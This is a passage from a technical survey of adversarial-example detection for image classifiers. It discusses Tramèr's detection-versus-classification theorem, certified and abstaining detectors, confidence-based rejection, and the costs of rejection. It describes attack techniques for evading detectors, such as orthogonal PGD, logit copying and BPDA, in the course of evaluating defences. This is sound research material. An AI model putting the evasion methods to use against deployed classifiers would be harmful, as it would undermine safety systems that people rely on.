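| Roth and others | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu and others (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
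| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L-infinity 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the estimate was higher than the best classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget. The exceptions were a detector tested on ImageNet and the one by Roth et al. Most of the implied classifiers would be far beyond the state of the art, as Tramèr says, but the estimate for Feinman's detector was only 7 points higher, and the estimate for another was only 2 points higher.

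Classifiers have improved since, but some of these results are still implausible. The figures for the Mahalanobis detector imply a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 10/255, while today's best classifiers reach about 75% at the smaller size of 8/255.

The theorem doesn't prove that any of the 12 results is wrong. Either the designers had made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing, or their detectors were weaker than they appeared. The second explanation is much more likely, because most teams had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of them. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one warning sign of a mistaken proof is that its method would also yield a much stronger result that goes unmentioned. Tramèr compares the detector results to such proofs.

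Tramèr had to treat results against fixed attacks as worst-case results, though not every team had claimed they were. The survey is therefore evidence that these detectors would fail against an attacker who knows about them. It doesn't cast doubt on the detection rates the teams measured against the attacks they used.

### Detectors that come with a proof

Certified detectors avoid the problem of weak attacks. Sheikholeslami and colleagues train one network with an extra "abstain" class and prove, for individual test images, that no change within the budget leads to a wrong label.

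The proof uses interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that every number in the network could take. Suppose one input can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit in the next layer adds the first input to −2 times the second. The unit's value must then lie between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Repeating this layer by layer gives ranges for the logits. An image passes if, for every wrong class, either the correct class or "abstain" always scores at least as high. Because the method ignores links between values, the ranges are usually too wide, and some safe images fail.

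Tramèr compared the certified detector with a certified classifier by Zhang and others at half the budget, both on CIFAR-10:

| Detector's L-infinity budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The results agree closely with the factor of two, and the certified detector is fast, unlike the detector in the proof. But there are only two pairs of results, and both teams used interval bounds, so shared weaknesses of that method could explain part of the match. Tramèr also says the theorem means less for certified defences. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a good classifier by checking every image within the budget, so a slow classifier having higher certified accuracy than a fast one wouldn't be surprising.

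*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gave the network several abstain classes, since one may not cover every kind of adversarial image. On CIFAR-10, a small network did best with four. It did worse with ten than with one because several classes caught the same images, but an additional penalty on unused classes fixed this. A larger network with several abstain classes lowered PGD's success rate at 8/255 from 63.6% to 60.3%.

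That network also failed to label 56.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 4.2% for the best adversarially trained transformer. Its guarantee holds, but its clean accuracy is too low for almost anyone to use it.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) points out that a certified classifier can also serve as a detector without an abstain class. The system accepts an image only if it can prove that the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε of it. If an attacker changed a correctly classified photograph by at most ε, the original photograph is within ε of the altered image, so any label the system accepts must be correct. The system therefore catches every adversarial example within the ε budget, but it also rejects clean images for which the proof fails.

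### Would a slow classifier be surprising?

The survey's conclusion depends on the premise, which Tramèr can't prove, that a robust classifier would be a breakthrough even if it were hopelessly slow. The classifier in the proof is very slow because it has so many images to check. With a search radius of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, for a total of up to about 10²⁹³¹ images.

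An exhaustive search may not always be necessary. Any image within the search radius that the detector accepts gives the correct label, so following the gradient of the detector's score might find one quickly. But an attacker who knew the search method could look for altered images on which it fails. Designers who believe their detector's results could run the gradient search themselves and measure how robust the resulting classifier is.

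Tramèr's main argument for the premise is that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but it is hard to achieve the same accuracy on new images. The gains from synthetic images weaken this argument, because the diffusion models that produced them had learned from the same 50,000 photographs. Developers were in effect using computation to make up for missing data.

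However, that computation took place during training, while the classifier in the proof does its extra computation after it receives an image. There is less evidence that extra computation helps at that stage. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that do extra computation on each input. None of these defences improved on ordinary fixed models, and all took longer to run.

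Gluch and colleagues also prove that such computation can help in principle. They construct a task in which a defender who keeps computing after receiving the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions. The task is artificial, and it is generative, meaning one input can have many correct answers, so the result doesn't show that slow image classifiers would be more robust.

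How hard detection is also depends on whether the task is classification or generation. An earlier version of this work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), proves that defending by detection and defending by giving correct answers are equivalent for classification. For generative tasks, it presents a case where a defender can give correct answers but can't detect the attack, even though one would expect detection to be easier. One reason for the difference is that an image has only one correct label. If two classifiers disagree about it, at least one is wrong, so a detector can treat the disagreement as a warning, whereas two different answers to a generative task may both be right.

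These results support Tramèr's conclusion for classification without depending on his proof. In their setting, attackers may submit any input but have limited computing power, and the detector only has to flag adversarial inputs at a noticeably different rate from natural ones.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

The proof requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. All the usual norms do, but the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't, so the proof doesn't apply to patches. Detecting patches could be much easier than classifying patched images correctly, or about as hard.

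Building a detector from a classifier also requires a midpoint between any two images. Tramèr states this result for every metric, but L0 is an exception. Changing one pixel is a change of size 1 under L0, and no image lies at distance 1/2 from both the original and the altered image. With an L0 budget of 1, the detector would have no other images to search and would never reject an image.

A more important limit is that the theorem covers only worst-case attackers. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the adversarial images made by one popular program, but someone who knows the detector can always evade it. The detector may still be useful to a website whose attackers all use that program, but it doesn't imply a robust classifier, because the search could find an image that the detector wrongly accepts.

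### Attackers who may change an image by any amount

Abstaining can be far more useful against attackers outside the norm-ball framework. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an image's internal features any distance, but only along a random direction or within a small random set of directions.

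Every classifier that must always answer provably fails against an attacker who can move an image's features far enough in a random direction. For nearly every image in at least one class, the attack succeeds with a probability of almost one half. The classifier has to divide the whole feature space among its classes, so the attacker often ends up in a region assigned to another class.

A classifier that can abstain can reject any image whose features are farther than a distance τ from every training example. To fool it, an attacker has to move an image's features into the small region around an example of another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r and there are n features, the chance that a random direction hits its region is at most about (cτ/r)ⁿ⁻¹, where c is a constant. If cτ/r is below 1, this chance shrinks exponentially with n.

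This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem. His classifier undoes an attack by searching near the submitted image, but here the original may be any distance away, in a direction the defender doesn't know. The result also depends on the direction being random. A white-box attacker follows gradients towards the wrong class, so the advantage of abstaining could be much smaller in practice.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker submit any images. They argue that the defender must then be able to abstain, because nobody can reliably label images unlike anything in the training data. In their view, the defender also needs to see the submitted images as a group, without labels, because otherwise an attacker who finds one error can submit the same image repeatedly, and it may look normal each time.

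The Rejectron algorithm trains a classifier and then looks for a second one that agrees with it on the training images but often disagrees on the submitted ones. It rejects the images on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers. For tasks with two classes, the share of errors and the share of ordinary images rejected are both at most about √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the allowed classifiers are. If d is 100 and n is 1,000,000, that is about 1%, ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that one of the allowed classifiers is always right.

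The theory hasn't carried over well to deep networks. Palumbo and colleagues tested a version of Rejectron on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 14.5%, and the best setting they found rejected no images.

Palumbo and colleagues also built their own system. Before classifying the submitted images, it continues adversarial training on them, using its own predictions as labels. It then rejects images close to a decision boundary. Its robust accuracy with detection was 73.9%, compared with 51.6% without rejection. They are somewhat reassured that this is below the 79% that Tramèr's theorem would allow, given the best classifier at 4/255. But that limit applies to fixed models, and their model changes with every batch.

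Training on the submitted images added little, since the system still scored 72.5% without it. The score was more likely high because the attacker never had the final network. The defender trained that network with private randomness after the attack, so the attacker had to compute the adversarial images on copies, as in a transfer attack. The 73.9% score is therefore not comparable to the white-box results for adversarially trained classifiers.

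## Detection and adversarial training together

A detector helps an adversarially trained classifier only if it rejects images that the classifier would mislabel. It rejects fewer of them when the detector and classifier often fail on the same images, and an attacker who knows about both will look for such images.

### A ledger for 2,000 images

In a hypothetical example, a system receives 1,000 clean images and 1,000 attacked ones. On its own, the classifier correctly labels 930 of the clean images and 700 of the attacked ones. The detector rejects 50 clean images, including 10 that the classifier would have mislabelled.

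If the attacker targets only the classifier, the detector catches 180 of the 300 attacked images that fool the classifier. It also rejects 70 attacked images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. If the attacker targets both the classifier and the detector, the detector catches only 15 of the 300 and rejects 35 that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

| Images and system | Correct label | Wrong label | Rejected |
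|---|---|---|---|
| clean, classifier alone | 930 | 70 | 0 |
| clean, with detector | 890 | 60 | 50 |
| attacked, classifier alone | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| attacked, with detector, attacker ignores it | 630 | 120 | 250 |
| attacked, with detector, attacker aims at both | 665 | 285 | 50 |

The detector rejects 60% of the misclassified images when the attacker ignores it, but only 5% when the attacker takes it into account. It rejects just as many clean images in both cases. Against an attacker who knows about the detector, combining it with adversarial training helps only on images where no single change within the perturbation budget both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

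### A separate detector in front of a robust classifier

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, borrowed a detector from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. A simple filter predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours. The detector rejects an image if the average difference between the real and predicted values is higher than in any of 50,000 clean training images. They tested it with PGD on an ordinary MNIST network and on one that Mądry's group had trained for an L-infinity budget of 0.3. It never rejected a clean image, and its detection rates were:

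| Budget | Attacks on the ordinary network | Attacks on the robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 99.9% |

The robust network can correctly classify images with small perturbations, and the filter can detect large ones, so they fail at different perturbation budgets. Together they had an accuracy of at least 96% at every budget up to 0.5.

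However, the attacks were designed to fool only the network, not the detector. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so nobody can tell which digit it was. The detector accepts the grey image because the filter predicts every pixel exactly, except at the edges. Worst-case accuracy at that budget is therefore closer to 10% than to 96%. Smooth changes may be a problem at smaller budgets too. Schöttle and colleagues noticed that attacks on the robust network changed neighbouring pixels more evenly, which made the attacks harder to detect.

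A better argument for this design is that adversarial training might protect the detector as well as the classifier. Many detectors use a classifier's logits or internal features, and an attacker can evade them by giving the altered image the logits of a clean image from another class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* used this method on a detector by Roth and others, which checks how the logits shift when it adds random noise to the image. The detection rate fell from the reported 71.4% to 0%. But the paper notes that copying logits is hard when the classifier is adversarially trained, and leaves open how well the detector would work with such a classifier.

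Adding a defence to adversarial training can also reduce robustness, as with thermometer encoding. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* evaluates thirteen defences, including ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net had 32% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training alone gives the same ResNet-18 more than 40%. The likely reason is again that the attack used in training was weak, this time because it was ineffective against ME-Net's randomness.

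### Teaching a classifier to be unsure

A classifier can also reject inputs itself by refusing to answer when its confidence is low. Ordinary adversarial training works against this because it rewards high confidence on altered images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argued that this reward also explains why robustness to attacks under one norm carries over so poorly to others. A network can't sensibly extend a confident label indefinitely in every direction from an image, since it would eventually reach images of other classes, but it can extend low confidence without that limit.

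Their method, CCAT, trains on clean images with the usual labels and on altered images with softened ones. For an altered image, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal probabilities for all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · 1/K, where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ

With the paper's setting of ρ = 10, λ falls quickly as the change to the image grows. For ten classes and a change one tenth the size of the budget, λ is 0.35 and the target probability for the correct class is 41%. At half the budget, λ is 0.001 and the target is about 10% for every class. The training attack searches for the change that gives some wrong class the highest confidence, because only confident mistakes get past the rejection threshold.

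Stutz and colleagues trained CCAT only on L-infinity perturbations and tested it on perturbations in several norms. They let every network reject low-confidence images, with a threshold that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. The table gives error rates under attack on CIFAR-10. TRADES used a larger network than the other two.

| Attack | Adversarial training | TRADES | CCAT |
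|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.03 (used in training) | 62.7% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity 0.06 | 93.7% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| L2 2 | 98.4% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| L1 24 | 98.4% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| L0 10 | 74.4% | 36.9% | 23.0% |

CCAT did worst on the attack it had trained for but best on attacks using the three other norms. With no images rejected, it also misclassified fewer clean images, 10.1% compared with 16.6% for adversarial training and 15.2% for TRADES.

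On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the best single attack run produced an error rate of 23.6% against CCAT, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues concluded that CCAT was harder to attack. But the larger gap for CCAT suggests that each run missed many adversarial examples that others found, so a better attack would probably find more.

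### Estimating the probability of the correct label

Confidence is an imperfect guide because a network can be confident and wrong. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) starts from true confidence, the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the network's confidence in its label is above 50%, the true confidence is the same number if the label is right, but below 50% if the label is wrong, because the correct class then shares the remaining probability with the other classes. A system that knew the true confidence could therefore reject every mistake the network makes with confidence above 50%.

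A deployed system doesn't know the correct class, so Pang and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate a correction factor A between 0 and 1:

rectified confidence = confidence × A

If the classifier gives an altered image of a pig 70% for airliner and 20% for pig, the ideal A is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Multiplying the 70% confidence by this A gives a rectified confidence of 20%. If the predicted label is correct, the ideal A is 1. The classifier and the extra network train together on adversarial examples.

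The method provably still separates right labels from wrong ones when A is slightly off. If A's error is at most 0.05, the method works on every image with a confidence above 52.6%, but only about half of the adversarial images in the test were above that threshold. The proof also assumes that A is this accurate on the attacked image, and an informed attacker will try to make it inaccurate.

Rejecting images by rectified confidence instead of ordinary confidence improved accuracy only slightly. Under PGD with 100 steps and 10 restarts, a ResNet-18 correctly classified 57.3% of the CIFAR-10 images it accepted when it rejected by ordinary confidence, and 58.2% when it rejected by rectified confidence. Under 10-step PGD, rejecting by true confidence, which is unavailable in practice, gave 88.8%, so a better estimate of true confidence could help much more.

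Two other results look stronger than they are. Accuracy among accepted images was 84.3% under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack does nothing to avoid rejection and returns the unaltered image when it fails. In a Carlini-Wagner test, the average L2 change rose from 0.87 to 3.28 when the attack also had to avoid rejection. To be accepted in that test, an altered image had to score higher than half of the training images, a far stricter threshold than one that accepts 95% of correctly labelled images.

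### What stronger attacks found

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) attacked both methods again with a larger set of attacks designed for classifiers that can reject images. They also tested a consistency check like Palumbo and colleagues', which rejects an image if PGD can change its label with a small perturbation, here at most about 1.4/255. Because the check has no usable gradient, they used BPDA to search for images that keep the same wrong label after the check's PGD step.

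The table gives robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10, calculated from the reported losses. Each method's threshold rejected about 5% of the clean images that its classifier labelled correctly.

| Method | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial training, rejects low confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES, rejects low confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% |
| rectified confidence | 48.8% | 11.3% |
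| adversarial training with consistency check | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES with consistency check | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, neither CCAT nor rectified confidence beat adversarial training with a simple confidence threshold. CCAT's main claim was about attacks under other norms, which Chen and colleagues didn't test. But CCAT was weak even against the kind of attack it was trained on, which makes its earlier L2, L1 and L0 results doubtful.

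Adding the consistency check improved on a confidence threshold by about 7 percentage points. Palumbo and colleagues had measured either 63.4% or 45.8% for the same kind of system, and 57% lies between the two. This is the best evidence so far that rejection adds something to adversarial training against informed attackers. But Chen and colleagues tested their own method, and outside researchers might find a stronger attack.

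### One robust detector for each class

Yin, Kolouri and Rohde (2019), in *GAT*, used adversarial training to build the detectors themselves. For ten classes, they trained ten detectors. The detector for pigs, for example, learns to accept clean pigs and to reject images of everything else, however an attacker alters them within the budget. If dₖ(x) is the detector's estimate that x is a genuine member of class k, its training minimises:

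average over class k of loss(dₖ(x), 1) + average over other classes of max{ loss(dₖ(x + δ), 0) : δ in Δ }

One version of the system chooses a label with an ordinary classifier, then checks it with that label's detector. The other has no separate classifier and returns the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejects the image if that score is low.

On MNIST, the version with a classifier detected every attack that ignored the detectors. It did much worse against an attack that first changed the classifier's label and then targeted the detector. The version without a classifier was more robust. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took an average L2 change of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for the best of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested. But within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, its error rate was similar to that of Mądry's adversarially trained classifier, so it offered little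 improvement in robustness.

Because the method's design was simple and Yin and colleagues had tested it carefully, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry initially expected it to withstand their attacks, but they circumvented it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* lists it among the defences trained against too weak an attack.

### A robust detector for an ordinary classifier

A developer can avoid the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training by leaving the classifier unchanged and adversarially training only the detector. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) did this with RADAR in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*.

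Their training attack, orthogonal PGD, comes from earlier work by Bryniarski and others. It deals with conflicts between the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector. For an image with two pixel values, suppose the gradient for fooling the classifier is (3, 1) and the gradient for evading the detector is (−1, 1). A step along (3, 1) would make the image easier to detect. Orthogonal PGD removes the conflicting part, which leaves (2, 2). A small step in this direction still helps fool the classifier and has almost no effect on the detector.

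RADAR reduced the share of images on which orthogonal PGD evaded the CIFAR-10 detectors from 84% to 1%, at a 5% false-positive rate. The attack used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

These results are too good to accept without further tests. Lapid and colleagues found that detection generally improved as the attacker's budget grew, and that attacks with smaller budgets succeeded on up to 17% of images. An attacker with a larger budget can still make the smaller change, so the larger-budget attacks must have missed adversarial examples. Tramèr's theorem gives another reason for doubt. One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had 94.2% clean accuracy, and no attack got past its detector. Allowing for false positives, the system would have about 89% robust accuracy with detection at 16/255. That would imply a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, but the best classifiers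 today reach about 75%.

### "Learning to Verify"

In November 2026, Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported much more modest results for a similar design. They train an ordinary classifier and make a copy of it, called the verifier. The classifier stays fixed while the verifier learns to label altered images correctly.

The training attack picks a wrong class r for each image x with correct label y. It then takes seven PGD steps within 8/255 to minimise:

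loss(classifier, r) − loss(verifier, y) + 0.05 · G

The first term pushes the classifier towards the wrong class, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct one. G measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from those of a genuine member of class r. To compute it, Vashagh and Razavi-Far select up to 256 activations per class that best distinguish genuine members from adversarial imitations. They call these patterns signatures and use them only in training.

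The verifier then trains on both versions of the image with the correct label. An extra loss term keeps its probabilities on clean images close to the classifier's.

The classifier chooses a label, and the system computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the verifier gives that label. If the classifier chooses "airliner" and the verifier gives airliner only 3%, the score is 0.97. The system rejects the image if the score is above a threshold for that class, set so that about 5% of clean images exceed it. Each image needs only one run through each network.

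The table gives the share of successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifier that also got past the detector. Each L-infinity attack had a budget of 8/255 and targeted the detector being tested.

| Detector | Attacks that get past it |
|---|---|
| verifier | 57.2% |
| logistic model on internal activations | 98.0% |
| energy score, based on all the logits | 99.3% |
| classifier's confidence | 99.4% |
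| simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% |

Two stronger L-infinity attacks that the verifier was not trained on evaded it at almost the same rate. The rate was 56.9% on SVHN and 51.3% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

Nearly all of the benefit comes from adversarially training the verifier. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the bypass rate from 53.8% to 99.8%. The signatures made detection slightly worse. Removing them lowered the bypass rate in the main test from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier then labelled clean images less accurately.

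An L2 attack got past the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10. This was a very hard test because the attack had a budget of 3.0, which is six times the usual one and larger than the L2 length of any change that 8/255 allows. The same attack succeeded only 37.6% of the time on STL-10. STL-10 images have nine times as many pixels, so if the networks used them at full size, the same budget allowed a much smaller change to each value.

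The comparison does not include an adversarially trained classifier. The verifier is nearly one itself, since it learns to label altered images correctly. Its clean accuracy is 85.7%, about the same as the 84.6% of Amini and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18. A developer could use the verifier's label and drop the ordinary classifier.

In a rough comparison, adding the verifier seems to improve clean accuracy by a few points, with no clear gain in robustness. Nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier and 57% of those got past the verifier, so the system stopped about 43%. The true figure may be lower, because each attack had to aim for one wrong class chosen in advance. Gonçalves and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 44% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on its own. On clean images, the classifier is right 93.0% of the time and the system rejects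 5.5%, so the system accepts and correctly labels at least 87.4%.

It is also unknown what the verifier would add to a classifier that was already adversarially trained. Two networks trained in similar ways may well fail on the same images, as in the last row of the ledger.

### Mixing two classifiers, or cleaning the rejected images

MixedNUTS, by Bai and others, also combines an ordinary classifier with a robust one, but always returns a label. It takes a weighted average of their probabilities:

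mixed probabilities = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

Suppose α is 0.6. On a clean image of a pig, the robust classifier wrongly ranks airliner above pig, 55% to 40%, while the ordinary one gives pig 99%. The mixture gives pig about 64%. On an altered image of the pig, the ordinary classifier gives airliner 100%, but the robust one gives pig 85% and airliner 15%, so the mixture gives pig 51% and airliner 49%.

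The mixture is guaranteed to be right, whatever the ordinary classifier predicts, if the robust classifier's lead for the correct class is greater than (1 − α)/α, or 67 percentage points when α = 0.6. The robust classifier therefore needs to be very confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. MixedNUTS increases this difference in confidence by rescaling the robust classifier's logits, without retraining either network.

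*VanillaBench* reports that MixedNUTS loses the least clean accuracy of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the L-infinity list. Its clean accuracy is about 95.2%, which is 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model. MixedNUTS combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and it can still fail when the robust classifier does, since an attacker can easily fool the ordinary one at the same time.

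A system can also clean suspicious images instead of refusing to classify them. DDAD, a defence from 2025, uses a version of the maximum mean discrepancy to judge whether incoming images look adversarial. It passes normal-looking images straight to the classifier and sends the others through a denoiser first, so most clean images keep the detail that purification would remove. But an attacker can try to get past the detector, or submit an image that still fools the classifier after denoising. Tests need to cover both attacks and handle gradients and randomness more carefully than tests of earlier purification defences did.

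### Watching the sequence of queries

Blacklight, a stateful detector from 2020, stores a short fingerprint of each image it receives and compares new fingerprints with earlier ones. If two are too similar, it treats the images as part of an attack. It requires no information about the classifier or what adversarial changes look like.

Query monitoring and adversarial training complement each other well. Krone and colleagues' black-box attack needed about eight times as many queries on a robust network, and each extra query gives the monitor another chance to detect the attack. However, attackers can adapt their queries to make them harder to match. Monitoring also can't catch a transfer attack, because the attacker does all the work on another model and may submit only one image. A white-box attacker can work offline too. In those two cases, the defence depends on the classifier and on any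 detector that judges single images.

### What rejection costs

Robust accuracy with detection doesn't account for the consequences of rejecting altered images. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may then be unable to determine how fast to go, and a person has to step in.

To account for this, they let the cost of a rejection depend on the size of the change, r. One of their formulas is:

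cost = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

With t = 2, the loss for rejecting a clean image is 1, the same as for a wrong label. The loss falls to 0.25 for rejecting an image perturbed by half the budget, and to 0 for one perturbed by the whole budget.

The penalty for rejecting altered images can change which method looks best. On MNIST at the training budget of 0.3, adversarial training with the consistency check had a loss of 0.039 when there was no penalty, compared with 0.060 for TRADES with a confidence threshold. With the formula above and t = 2, TRADES did better, with a loss of 0.075 compared with 0.133. Rejecting slightly altered images was an even bigger problem for CCAT. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection, but it rejected at least one version of 99.3% of test images when changes were limited to 0.02, or about five brightness steps.

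CCAT also failed on every CIFAR-10 test image when rejecting an image changed by up to 0.4/255 counted as an error. This failure matters less in practice, because saving the image with the usual 256 brightness levels would remove such changes.

The ledger shows how the cost of rejection affects whether a detector is worthwhile. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejection cost c, whatever the size of the change. Per 1,000 images, the detector changes the total cost by:

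- 50c − 10 for clean images
- 250c − 180 for attacked images, if the attacker ignores the detector
- 50c − 15 for attacked images, if the attacker aims at both

If c is 0.1, all three are negative, so the detector is worthwhile even without attacks, because it rejects some clean images that the classifier would have mislabelled. If c is 0.3, the detector adds 5 to the loss on clean images and removes 105 from the loss on attacked ones when the attacker ignores it. It is then worthwhile if more than about 4.5% of images are attacks. If the attacker targets both the classifier and the detector, the detector doesn't reduce the loss on attacked images and is never worthwhile. If c is 0.8, the detector increases the overall loss in every case.

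A good fallback for rejected images lowers c. Human review suits adversarial images because the changes are usually too faint to mislead a person, so a reviewer can often supply the label that the classifier missed. Rejection therefore causes little disruption for a website that can hold an upload for an hour, or a clinic where a specialist can look at a scan the same day. Rejection doesn't help a car that has to react within a second, unless the car has a safe default such as slowing down.

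Human reviewers also give attackers a new target. Someone who wants to disrupt a service can submit images that the detector is sure to reject, which is much easier than fooling the classifier. If each review takes 30 seconds, 10,000 such images take 83 hours to review. A system that relies on human review therefore needs to limit how many images each user can submit.
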